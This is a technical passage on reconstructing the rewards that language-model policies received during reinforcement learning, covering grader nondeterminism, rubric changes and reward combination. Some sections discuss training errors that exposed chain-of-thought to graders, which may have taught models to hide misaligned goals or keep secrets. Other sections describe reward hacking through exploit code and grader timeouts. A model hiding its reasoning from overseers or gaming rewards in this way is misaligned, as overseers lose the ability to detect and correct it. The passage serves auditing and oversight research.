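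The investigator can answer some questions without knowing which version of the reward model was in use. J has a positive advantage under both versions, so training encouraged it relative to the group in either case, and the investigator can report its advantage as either +0.23 or +1.00. To say whether training favoured J over K, they need to identify the checkpoint.

### Matching the checkpoint and checking the match

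The investigator first has to link the episode to the checkpoint that the grading process had loaded, using the job logs and the start times in the reward history. A planned update schedule helps only if the run followed one. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) switches from training the policy to training its rubric generator when rewards stay saturated, and switches back when the improvement levels off. The thresholds also adapt during the run, so the configuration doesn't show when the updates happened. The investigator also has to read the training code to see whether scoring came before or after the update within a step.

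The weights alone don't reproduce a score. Four other settings need restoring:

- **Tokenizer:** this program splits text into tokens. A different version can split the same answer differently and so change the reward model's input.
- **Prompt template:** this adds the markers that separate the user's prompt from the answer. Many reward models compute the score at the last token, so a missing end marker can change it for every answer. The template also determines where long answers get cut off.
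- **Precision:** the same weights give slightly different scores in 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The difference is usually small, but it can decide a near tie.
- **Score normalisation:** this rescales the raw output before training uses it, often with averages that change during the run.

When several reward models' scores are averaged, normalising each model's scores first can change which answer gets the higher reward. Christiano and colleagues generally used three predictors, normalised each one's output separately and then averaged the results. In a simpler case with two predictors, the first gives one answer 4 and another 0, and its scores typically vary by 4. The second gives them 0 and 2, and its scores typically vary by 1. The raw scores average 2 and 1, so the first answer gets the higher reward. Dividing each predictor's scores by their typical variation before averaging gives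 0.5 and 1, so the second answer does. An investigator who had all the weights but not the normalisation statistics would get this comparison wrong.

The final check is to rescore episodes from the same stretch of training whose original scores survive, and compare the two sets of scores. If every recomputed score is off by the same amount, the normalisation is the likely cause. Errors that appear only on long answers suggest a different cut-off length, and scattered errors suggest the wrong weights or template. Running the checkpoints on either side also helps, because the right one should match clearly better. Accuracy on a public benchmark is a poor substitute for this test, because two versions with similar accuracy can still score many individual answers differently. SAVE's reward model, for example, improved only from 76.0 to 77.3 percent on average across six benchmarks.

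Scores can be graded "recomputed" only if they match the recorded scores to the last recorded digit. Scores that are only close are estimates, and the typical mismatch is their error.

### Interpolating between saved checkpoints

Developers often save a reward model only every hundred steps or so. If it trained continuously between step $a$ and step $b$, an investigator can score the answer with both checkpoints and draw a straight line between the results:

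$$\hat{r}(t) = (1-\lambda)\, r_a + \lambda\, r_b, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-a}{b-a}$$

Suppose the old version in the example dates from step 400 and the new one from step 500. On the line, J's lead over K is then $0.3 - 1.1\lambda$, which reaches zero at about step 427, and K leads after that.

The true score may not follow a straight line between checkpoints. If its path is smooth and its curvature never exceeds $C$, the error is at most $C(b-a)^2/8$, so halving the gap between checkpoints cuts the worst-case error to a quarter. $C$ isn't known in advance, but an investigator with checkpoints from steps 400, 500 and 600 can estimate the error by predicting the scores at step 500 from the other two checkpoints and comparing them with the actual scores. This test usually overstates the error because it covers a gap twice as wide as the one between adjacent checkpoints.

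Suppose the test shows errors of up to 0.2 in the difference between two scores. The order of J and K is then uncertain from about step 409 to step 445 and fairly reliable outside that range. For a group inside the uncertain range, we can no longer tell whether training favoured J or K, although both advantages are still clearly positive. An interpolated value is always an estimate, however well the test goes.

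Interpolating between scores makes no sense when developers replace one finished reward model with another, because every reward came from one model or the other. The periodic schedule of Asghari and colleagues is an example. For continuous training, another option is to average the two checkpoints' weights and score with the resulting model, but its scores generally differ from the average of the two checkpoints' scores and need the same test.

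### Relabelled experience and several historical rewards

Some methods store episodes and train on them repeatedly. PEBBLE (Lee et al., 2021) learns a reward model from preferences between clips of behaviour while it trains the policy from a replay buffer of past experience. The survey *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how PEBBLE relabels the stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Relabelling keeps rewards consistent across old and new experience without collecting the episodes again, but it can also overwrite the rewards the policy first learned from.

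Reward models are still updated during training. *CoRe* (2026) builds a robot's reward from a written formula and a learned correction, updates the two on separate schedules, and relabels the whole buffer after each update. An investigator has to find out when each part was updated to know which versions of the formula and correction produced a given label.

Under relabelling, one episode can have several historical rewards. For example, an episode might enter the buffer at step 900 and be drawn three times during training, with the reward model changing at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000.

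| Step | Event | Label in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | The policy stores the episode | 0.7 |
| 950 | Training uses the episode | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | New reward model relabels the buffer | 0.2 |
| 1,400 | Training uses the episode | 0.2 |
| 2,000 | New reward model relabels the buffer | −0.1 |
| 2,700 | Training uses the episode | −0.1 |
| 3,000 | New reward model relabels the buffer | −0.3 |

The episode has three historical rewards: 0.7, 0.2 and −0.1. The buffer at the end of the run contains only −0.3, which no update used. An investigator who found that file could easily grade −0.3 as recorded and conclude that training always discouraged the behaviour, although the first two updates used positive rewards. The score itself changes here, whereas in *SLAI T-Rex-V2* reusing an answer changed its advantage but not its correctness score.

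Identifying a historical reward therefore requires an update number as well as an episode number. To recover every reward an episode received, the investigator needs the reward model from each period and a record of when training drew the episode from the buffer. If that record is lost but the reward model checkpoints survive, the investigator can score the episode with every version used while it was in the buffer. This gives a list of possible rewards, but doesn't show which of them the policy learned from, or how many times.

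## Language-model graders that score the same answer differently

An investigator can usually reproduce a reward model's score with the right checkpoint and settings, but a language-model grader can score the same answer differently on a second run, even with the same weights and instructions. A difference between the new score and the reward from training therefore doesn't show that either is wrong.

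Six causes can change the score. They enter the reward function $R(e, v, x, s, u)$ in different places, so an investigator needs different evidence for each.

| What changed | Argument | What recovers the original condition |
|---|---|---|
| The grader sampled different words | $u$ | The saved random seed and identical computation |
| The server processed the request in a batch of a different size | $u$ | Computation that ignored batch size at the time |
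| The answers appeared in a different order | $x$ | The logged order |
| Someone edited the prompt or rubric | $v$ | The text in force on that date |
| The training loop rewrote the rubric | $v$ | The rubric sent with that episode |
| The provider put a new model behind the same name | $v$ | The old model, if anyone can still run it |

A log of the score itself makes all of this unnecessary, but few investigators are so lucky.

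### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position it computes a number $z_i$ for every possible next token, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. If a grader's next token is its score, "8" might have a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the grader should always write 8. Many graders write out their reasoning before the score, which gives sampling more chances to change the result, because one different word early on can lead to a different argument and a different verdict.

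Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compare the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks, at temperature 1 and with the order of the answers randomised. On average, 13.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that grader's most common verdict for the task. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on ten, but each grader also had eight tasks on which more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its most common one. On one reasoning task the share reached 56 percent, which is possible because the graders could also declare a tie.

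The graders also scored each answer on its own 50 times, on a scale of 1 to 10. Repeated scores for the same answer typically varied by about 0.6 points.

Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to rank, so a grader should be more consistent on a group that contains an obvious failure. Groups from late in a training run may resemble Yagubyan's pairs more closely, since a policy that has settled on one way of doing a task writes similar answers. The study didn't look at training rewards, and its numbers can't replace a measurement of the grader's noise in a particular run.

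Yagubyan then repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature 0. Minority verdicts fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. Neither figure reached zero, so sampling was not the only cause of the disagreement.

### How other requests on the server change a score

Part of the remainder probably comes from the way servers process requests. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the effect through four steps:

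1. A processor keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.
2. A language model adds up thousands of products at every stage of its computation. The software splits these sums across the processor's cores, and the fastest way to split them depends on the batch size, which is how many requests it is processing together.
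3. The server forms batches from whatever requests arrive at about the same time, so the batch size depends on how busy the server is.
4. A grading request therefore produces slightly different numbers at a busy moment and at a quiet one. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable it can change which one comes out ahead, and all the text after that token may then differ.

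No text passes between requests. Only the batch size has an effect, and the person who sent the grading request can't see or control it.

Thinking Machines argue that the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's cores finish does not explain the variation in ordinary text generation, although engineers often give it as another explanation. They multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got identical results each time, and they point out that generating text rarely uses any operation whose result depends on which core finishes first. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs.

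Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace. A grader that writes a page of reasoning before its score has hundreds of tokens at which its outputs can diverge, compared with one or two for a grader that outputs a single number.

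Batch-invariant computation fixes this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines uses one fixed configuration for every batch, which runs about 20 percent slower than the standard library. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, needs more care because the software often has to split one long sum. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might use four pieces of 250 one time and a different split the next. With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

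Batch-invariant software makes generation moderately slower. Generating 1,000 short outputs with an eight-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after Thinking Machines improved the attention code. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a stricter case, a reinforcement learning run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model that was 2.4 times slower when the training and generation software had to match to the last bit. A grader only has to reproduce its own results, so the 42-second result is a better guide to the slowdown.

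Batch invariance doesn't guarantee the same result on a different graphics processor or a different version of PyTorch. To reproduce a score sampled at a temperature above 0, the developer must also save the random seed during training. If the original grader ran on ordinary software, re-running it on batch-invariant software gives a repeatable score, but that score may differ from the historical one.

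### Answer order

Yagubyan attributes the disagreement that remained at temperature 0 to the server. But the order of the answers varied at random, so the 2.8 and 7.9 percent figures probably mix server effects with a preference for one position. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one comparison split 50-50, which is about what would happen if a grader always picked the answer it saw first.

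In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured separately how rerunning a comparison and swapping the order of the answers affect a grader's verdict. They tested 16 graders at temperature 0 on two sets of paired answers, repeating each comparison three to five times in each order. Repeated runs mostly agreed, with an average test-retest reliability (where 1 is perfect) of 0.943 on one set and 0.911 on the harder one. Swapping the order had a larger effect, with the median grader changing its verdict on 9 percent of pairs in the first set and 17 percent in the harder set.

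A grader can be almost perfectly repeatable and still depend heavily on the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992, the highest in the group, but the share of its verdicts favoring the first position was 19 percentage points from an even split. An investigator who re-ran this grader several times with the answers in the same order would see near-perfect agreement and could conclude that the historical verdict was certain. But that verdict might have been the opposite if the training code had presented the answers in the other order.

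Answer order matters only for graders that see several answers at once, and it is one of the easier causes to deal with. If the log contains the order, the investigator can restore it. If not, the investigator can grade each pair in both orders to see whether order could have changed the verdict. For most pairs, the verdict will be the same in both orders.

### Edited prompts and rubrics

Rewording a grading prompt may change the reward, though a developer who does it for clarity may not think of it that way. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and ran both versions 20 times on ten tasks with each grader. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 task-grader pairs. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the majority of 20 verdicts can differ between runs of the same prompt when a comparison is nearly even. Even so, an investigator should treat a reworded prompt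 as a new grader until a comparison on stored episodes shows otherwise.

Two rubrics that both produce a total out of 1,000 can also give quite different rewards if one asks for several separate scores and the other for a single overall score. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese essays written as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The rubric asks for five scores of up to 200 points each, which are added together. When Sunkavalli asked for a single overall score on some of the same essays instead, the graders' average severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores, depending on the model.

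The number of criteria in each request can matter too. When a grader scores several criteria in one reply, its overall impression of the answer tends to make the scores more alike, an effect known as halo. In Sunkavalli's test, asking for each criterion in a separate request reduced a measure of this effect from 0.31 to 0.16. A developer might well split a long grading request into several to save time or avoid formatting errors in the output, without editing the rubric. The component scores would still change, and a reward history that tracks only the rubric file would not show why.

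### Rubrics that evolve during training

Some training methods change the rubric by design. When every answer meets a criterion, it no longer separates good answers from bad ones, so the training loop replaces it with a harder one. *RARE*, the method for training a script writer, does this, and its replacement criteria broke most of the ties among scripts that had earned full credit.

Those broken ties can mislead an investigator. Suppose two patches for the leap-year bug are graded on a clarity rubric with four yes-or-no criteria, each worth 0.25. Both patches meet all four criteria, so both score 1 and both advantages are zero. Later the training loop replaces the criterion "uses descriptive variable names" with "explains why the old rule failed", which only one patch meets. Re-scored with the new rubric, the patches get 1 and 0.75, and their advantages become +0.125 and −0.125. An investigator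 who relied on these new scores would wrongly conclude that training favored explanations when the patches were first graded.

If a criterion disappeared from the rubric because every answer had come to meet it, it probably had a large effect on training earlier in the run. Anyone who looks only at the final rubric will miss the rewards that taught the policy to meet that criterion.

Average scores from such a run are hard to interpret for the same reason. A harder rubric lowers the average even when the policy is improving, so a falling average may reflect only a change of rubric. Scoring a fixed set of old answers with each version of the rubric separates the effect of the rubric from changes in the policy.

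When a language model writes the rubric, both the rubric and the grader's verdict under it are random draws. If the original rubric text is available, only the verdict is uncertain. If it isn't, the investigator can ask the same model to write new rubrics for the task, but these are samples of what the rubric might have been. Scoring an answer under ten regenerated rubrics shows how much its score depends on the criteria, and the scores usually span a wider range than ten scores under one rubric. Some methods also train the model that writes the rubrics, as *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* does, so the investigator needs the right checkpoint of that model too.

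### A new model behind the same name

Developers often rent a grader from another company and request it under a name such as "latest" or a model name with no date. The provider can then replace the model without any change to the developer's code.

Sunkavalli's study gives an idea of how large the effect could be. In it, five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider all scored the same Portuguese essays three times with the same rubric.

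| Older and newer grader | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They didn't follow a pattern that an investigator could correct for, since Sonnet became more generous with one release and much harsher with the next. Temperature had little effect on the averages by comparison, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0 shifted no grader's average by more than 9 points.

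Sunkavalli called every model through a hosting platform, so some of the differences may come from the platform's software rather than the models' weights. The study can't separate the two, which limits what it shows about the models. This matters less for recovering rewards, because the grader used in training was also a model running on particular serving software. Like Yagubyan, Sunkavalli studied finished answers and not training rewards.

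A change in severity would cancel out of the advantages if it were the same for every answer and the same version graded every episode in the group, but either condition can fail. On two of the four English essay sets, graders marked strong essays down more than weak ones relative to human raters, so severity can depend on quality. A provider that switches models while a group is being graded causes the same problem as the half-restarted workers.

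A provider can also withdraw a grader. Sunkavalli had collected the Portuguese data but not yet the English data when the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 as a legacy model, and the platform began rejecting requests. This was discovered at the next check with a fixed test set of 12 essays, when all 12 requests failed. Sunkavalli kept the Portuguese scores but had no English scores from that model.

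An investigator in that position cannot re-run the original grader. Its successor may not reproduce the original scores, since Sonnet 4.5 gave the same essays 45 points more on average. The investigator could correct for an average difference if enough of the old grader's scores survived, for example on an anchor set. That would give an estimate of each episode's reward, with an error that includes any remaining disagreement between the two models about individual answers.

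### What re-running the grader can establish

In the best case, the investigator has the same model, prompt, rubric, answer order and temperature. Re-running the grader many times then shows the distribution the historical score came from, but not the score itself.

Take a grader that passes a certain answer with probability 0.9. The original call and one re-run disagree if one passes the answer and the other fails it:

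$$2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$$

Two gradings of the same answer disagree 18 percent of the time, even though nothing has changed. For a group of eight such answers, the chance that all eight keep their verdicts is $0.82^8$, or about 20 percent. An investigator who re-scores the group once will therefore get at least one verdict that differs from the original about 80 percent of the time.

More re-runs don't solve this. With 100 re-runs, the investigator can estimate the pass rate of 0.9 to within about 0.03, and the best guess for the original verdict is "pass". That guess has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, even after a million re-runs. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 95 percent of the time, so a vote of 11 is a good way to find a grader's usual verdict. But a single verdict matched the majority of 50 only 86.6 percent of the time. If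 training called the grader once per comparison, as it often does to save money, 86.6 percent is the figure that describes how often a majority vote recovers the historical verdict.

The same limit applies to numerical scores. With Yagubyan's typical variation of 0.6 points out of ten, one re-score differs from the historical score by about $0.6\sqrt{2} = 0.85$ points. Averaging many re-scores can reduce the difference only to about 0.6, because the historical score was itself a single random draw.

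The effect of 0.6 points of noise depends on the component's weight. In the leap-year example, clarity has a weight of 0.1, so this much noise moves the combined reward by about 0.006. Episode C's advantage was +0.02, so it would probably stay positive. If clarity were the whole reward, the same noise would move the reward by about 0.06.

Averaged re-scores can also hide what happened in a group. If all eight answers have a pass rate of 0.9, their averages are equal and every advantage computed from them is zero, as if the policy learned nothing. But the chance that all eight passed is only $0.9^8$, or 43 percent. There is a 38 percent chance that exactly one failed, in which case that answer got an advantage of −0.875, the other seven got +0.125, and training pushed the policy away from an answer that was no worse than the rest. To describe what the optimiser received, the investigator should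 simulate whole groups by drawing one score per answer, compute the advantages each time, and report how often each outcome occurs.

Other records can narrow the possibilities. For example, if the trainer dropped groups with equal rewards and its log lists this group as dropped, then either all eight answers passed or all eight failed. With a pass rate of 0.9, eight failures are so unlikely that the investigator can assume all eight passed.

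Like other random errors, this noise mostly cancels in an average over many episodes. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a grader that rated flattery in answers written to show seven levels of it. Across three temperatures, the correlation between the grader's average scores and the intended levels stayed at about 0.88, while the variation in individual scores grew roughly tenfold.

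How much a re-run varies also depends on the grader. Sunkavalli found that sampling at temperature 0.7 caused between 38 and 100 percent of the variation between repeated scores, and one grader became fully repeatable at temperature 0. If training used a grader like that at temperature 0, an investigator can realistically recompute the exact reward. For most other graders, the investigator should report a distribution and label the value as estimated. The platform Sunkavalli used didn't accept a random seed, so draws couldn't be repeated deliberately.

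### What the grader was shown

These calculations all assume that the investigator sends the grader the same input the training code did. The most serious known exceptions involve the policy's chain of thought, which developers try to keep out of the reward.

Anthropic's April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes the error that exposed reasoning in about 8 percent of episodes. The error affected only three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which are reward models trained on human choices. Anthropic is uncertain how much the error affected the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason without showing it or to keep secrets.

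Those details are more useful than the total for reconstructing rewards, because an investigator can treat coding episodes as unaffected and look for the error in the other three areas. The effect of seeing the reasoning also depends on the grader. A fixed rule that compares a final number with the right answer may ignore the extra text, while a preference model that reads everything may not.

Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's repeated incidents also lists an earlier error that exposed reasoning in fewer than 0.01 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Another case it lists, with Claude Opus 4, seems to have come from unclear priorities about whether to keep reasoning away from the graders. Webull's news feed, summarising Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, gives a figure of at least 2.7 percent of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with new controls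 meant to bring it below 0.1 percent.

OpenAI built a system to detect such exposure and found a similar problem in past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's evidence that the exposure did little harm. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of episodes.

OpenAI compared the verdicts of a grader that saw the reasoning with those of a grader that didn't. Verdicts can also differ because of ordinary grader variability, so OpenAI measured a baseline with two graders that both lacked the reasoning and had slightly different prompts. Both pairs agreed at about the same rate, so showing the reasoning changed the verdicts no more than slightly rewording the prompt did.

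OpenAI also measured how much a model's reasoning reveals about its behaviour, and the result stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. The company repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on this measure, but it didn't repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion but objects that the baseline is noisy. If two graders that don't see the reasoning disagree on 3 percent of episodes because their prompts differ, an extra 1 percent caused by the reasoning would be hard to see. A large training run could still amplify an effect of that size. Redwood Research guesses that the run may have used ten trillion tokens. One percent of 1.5 percent of that is 1.5 billion tokens, which may be more training than most experiments on this question have used in total.

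The effect could also be rare and strong. Suppose the policy mentions a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and the grader marks down only those. That is 1.5 episodes in 100,000 across the whole run, so the graders would still agree on almost every episode. Over a long run, the policy might still learn to stop mentioning the wish while continuing to have it.

OpenAI partly addressed this by training models under deliberate pressure on their reasoning. All but one of these models had more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change. Redwood Research finds this convincing for those properties, but notes that rare remarks about misaligned goals may respond differently. It estimates about a 3 percent chance that the exposure suppressed such remarks, and says the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident had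 raised.

Redwood Research suggests a better measure than the rate of agreement. Graders with and without access to the reasoning score the same answers, using several prompts for each, and the average difference between their rewards is divided by the standard deviation of the reward over training. This measures how much of the reward signal came from the reasoning. Positive and negative differences cancel in the average, so their spread is worth reporting too. Redwood Research expects the effect on the policy's reasoning to be roughly proportional to this measure. If the measure is one ten-thousandth, a million episodes would change the policy's reasoning about as much as a hundred episodes in which the reasoning alone decided the reward. This proportionality holds for simple training methods with small steps, but may not hold exactly for the methods that large developers use.

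Grading repeatedly can average out some of the noise. Suppose showing the grader the reasoning lowers the score by one point out of ten in 1 percent of episodes, an average effect of 0.01 points. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the difference between one score with the reasoning and one without has a standard deviation of about 0.85. The average effect would reach two standard errors after about $(2 \times 0.85 / 0.01)^2$, or 29,000, paired gradings. A large developer could easily run that many, but most outside investigators can't get access to the grader.

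More gradings help less when the effect appears only in rare episodes. A random sample of 1,000 affected episodes would contain about one in which the policy mentions a wish for power. The investigator should first search the transcripts for mentions of this wish, then compare the two graders on the episodes that contain them.

Finding the exposure in the first place takes less work. In its post on Anthropic, Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random examples of the exact text sent to the graders would probably have revealed an error affecting 8 percent of episodes, if the reader knew to look for it. If each example had an independent 8 percent chance of containing leaked reasoning, the chance of finding none in 100 examples would be about 1 in 4,000. If the error affected only 0.01 percent of episodes, the reader would miss it 99 percent of the time. An automated test could instead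 change only the reasoning in a stored episode and check whether the reward changes by more than the grader's normal variation.

Both checks require the text the grader received, which is a reason to store grading requests word for word. If only the transcript survives, the investigator has to rebuild the request from the training code used at the time, including the error.

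## Combining several scores into the number that entered the update

The score from one grader is usually only part of the reward. Training code adds several scores, applies gates and penalties, and compares the result with the rest of the group before updating the policy. An investigator who recovers every score can still get the direction of an update wrong by missing one of these later steps.

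### The combined reward

Most combined rewards fit one expression:

$$r(e,t) = \sum_k w_k(t,q)\, g_k(e,t)\, c_k(e) \;-\; \sum_j p_j(e)$$

Here $c_k(e)$ is the component score that grader $k$ gave episode $e$, and $w_k(t,q)$ is its weight at training step $t$ for tasks of type $q$. The gate $g_k$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on something else in the episode, usually another component score. The penalties $p_j$ cover faults such as an invalid tool call. In the leap-year example the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, and the engineer's fix added a gate that removed both scores from any episode in which the policy edited a test file.

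Developers add gates because policies tend to collect whichever component is easiest to raise. Verma trained a search agent on a plain weighted sum, and its scores for citing evidence and saving cost improved while its answers got worse. The version that worked was

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,(c_{\text{grounding}} + c_{\text{cost}} + c_{\text{redundancy}} + c_{\text{actions}})$$

where $F_1$ measures how far the words of the answer overlap with the reference answer. When $F_1$ is 0, the other components count for nothing. Their multiplier is 0.31 when $F_1$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when it is 1. Each episode therefore has its own effective weights, and no configuration file lists them.

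*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter gate that counts an easy component only if a harder one reaches a threshold. Verma recommends starting with a soft gate and switching to a strict one later, because almost every episode fails early in training and a strict gate would leave nothing to learn from. The reward history should include the date of that switch.

The weights can also change during training. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gradually raises the influence of one reward, and an investigator can read such a schedule from the configuration. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), the training process sets the weights for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, and the accuracy weight kept growing. *SAW* (2026) recalculates each weight from how much that component's scores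 vary within the current batch, relative to their average. Recomputing one episode's reward then requires the component scores of every episode in the batch, unless someone logged the weights.

Routing sets some weights to zero for some tasks. For example, OpenAI's Nerdy reward applied only to episodes with the Nerdy prompt. A component can also appear in the log without affecting the reward. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) checked every answer against the answer key in all their runs so they could measure how well each reward tracked correctness, but they gave the check zero weight except in the run that trained on it. Someone with the log but not the weights could easily mistake the check for part of the reward.

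### Why nobody can split a total afterwards

Suppose a reward gives test results a weight of 1, a reward model 0.5 and length −0.1, and the log contains only a total of 0.7. At least two quite different episodes fit:

| Tests | Reward model | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 1 | 0 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 |

The total gives one equation for three unknowns, so it doesn't determine whether the policy passed the tests with an answer that the reward model scored low or failed them with an answer that the reward model scored high. Collecting more episodes doesn't help, because each adds one equation and three more unknowns.

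*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that the advantage loses the same information when the code adds the scores before comparing the group. Swapping one of these episodes for the other would leave every advantage in the group unchanged. A total can therefore show how strongly training pushed towards an episode, but not which grader was responsible.

Other evidence can sometimes determine the individual scores. The transcript gives the length, and the test score can only be 0 or 1, so the reward-model score must be either −0.4 or 1.6. If a neighbouring checkpoint of the reward model now scores the answer at 1.4, and its error on comparable answers is at most 0.3, then the tests failed and the original score was 1.6. If the total was logged to one decimal place, it could be off by up to 0.05, so the reward-model score could be anywhere between 1.5 and 1.7.

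Some component scores themselves combine more than one check. In an experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a four-billion-parameter Qwen model earned 3.0 for a coding task if its code passed the real tests or if a test function it had written ran without an error. Code that compiled earned another 0.5. An honest solution and an exploit could both get 3.5, and a log of the separate components would show 3.0 and 0.5 for both. An investigator would have to run the real tests on the stored code to tell them apart.

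### When a grader returns nothing

If a grader times out or replies in a format the code can't parse, its score is missing from the sum, and the training code has to handle that. In the example above, suppose the tests pass and the reward model times out. If the code replaces the missing score with 0, the total is 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9. If it uses the group's average reward-model score, say −0.8, the total is 0.5. It might also drop the episode, which then has no reward, and the group has one fewer episode.

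When a grader times out, replacing the missing score with 0 gives the answer the worst possible score if the grader is a test suite, but a reward model has no natural zero. If most answers score between −3 and −1, a default of 0 makes the timeout the best result in the group, and the policy could learn to write answers that make the grader time out. When the missing score controls a gate, the default also determines whether the components behind the gate count toward the reward.

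If the grader didn't reply during training and a default score was used, that default is part of the historical reward. Re-scoring won't reproduce it, because the grader will probably reply the second time. Defaults are fairly easy to find in component scores, because a reward model almost never returns exactly 0 and a cluster of exact zeros therefore suggests a fallback value. In a total, the other terms hide these zeros. Verma's log format has flags for parsing errors and cut-off answers next to each reward, so these failures don't have to be inferred from the scores. A default of 0 is a false zero if training treats it as a failure, and so is a failure caused by a broken environment.

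### The goblin audit

OpenAI's search for why ChatGPT mentioned goblins so often illustrates what separate component scores make possible. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as a response without that personality.

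That pointed to the personality but not to the reward, since the Nerdy prompt itself asked for playful language. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of training outputs with and without the two words, task by task. It doesn't publish its formula, but for reward signal $k$ and one task, the comparison amounts to

$$U_k = \overline{c}_k(\text{with the words}) - \overline{c}_k(\text{without them})$$

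where the bars denote averages. This difference is the uplift, which for the Nerdy signal was positive in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets.

Holding the task fixed matters here too, because fantasy stories will mention goblins more often than answers to tax questions, and may score higher for reasons unrelated to the goblins.

OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the uplift, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2 percent is 21, with a positive uplift in 16. If the signal were unrelated to the words and each dataset were equally likely to show a positive or negative uplift, 16 or more of 21 would be positive about 1.3 percent of the time. Among 50 such signals, at least one would have about an even chance of doing that well. But production traffic had already linked the words to the Nerdy personality,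 so OpenAI wasn't searching blindly. With more datasets, the same percentage would be much harder to explain by chance.

The larger uncertainty is whether the score depended on the word "goblin" or on the style around it. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness, so the uplift would be positive in either case. An investigator could test this by changing only "goblin" to "bug" in the stored answers and scoring both versions with the original grader. OpenAI reports no such test, but it did find raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons among the other overused words, which fits a reward for a general style better than a reward for one word.

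Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain why a behaviour can spread in either case. They apply an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, to a training step. For a trait that anyone can read off the output, the change in its average level is

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where $s$ is the strength of the trait in an output and $\omega$ is the factor by which the update multiplied that output's probability. The trait becomes more common whenever outputs that have it gain probability, even if the reward code ignores it.

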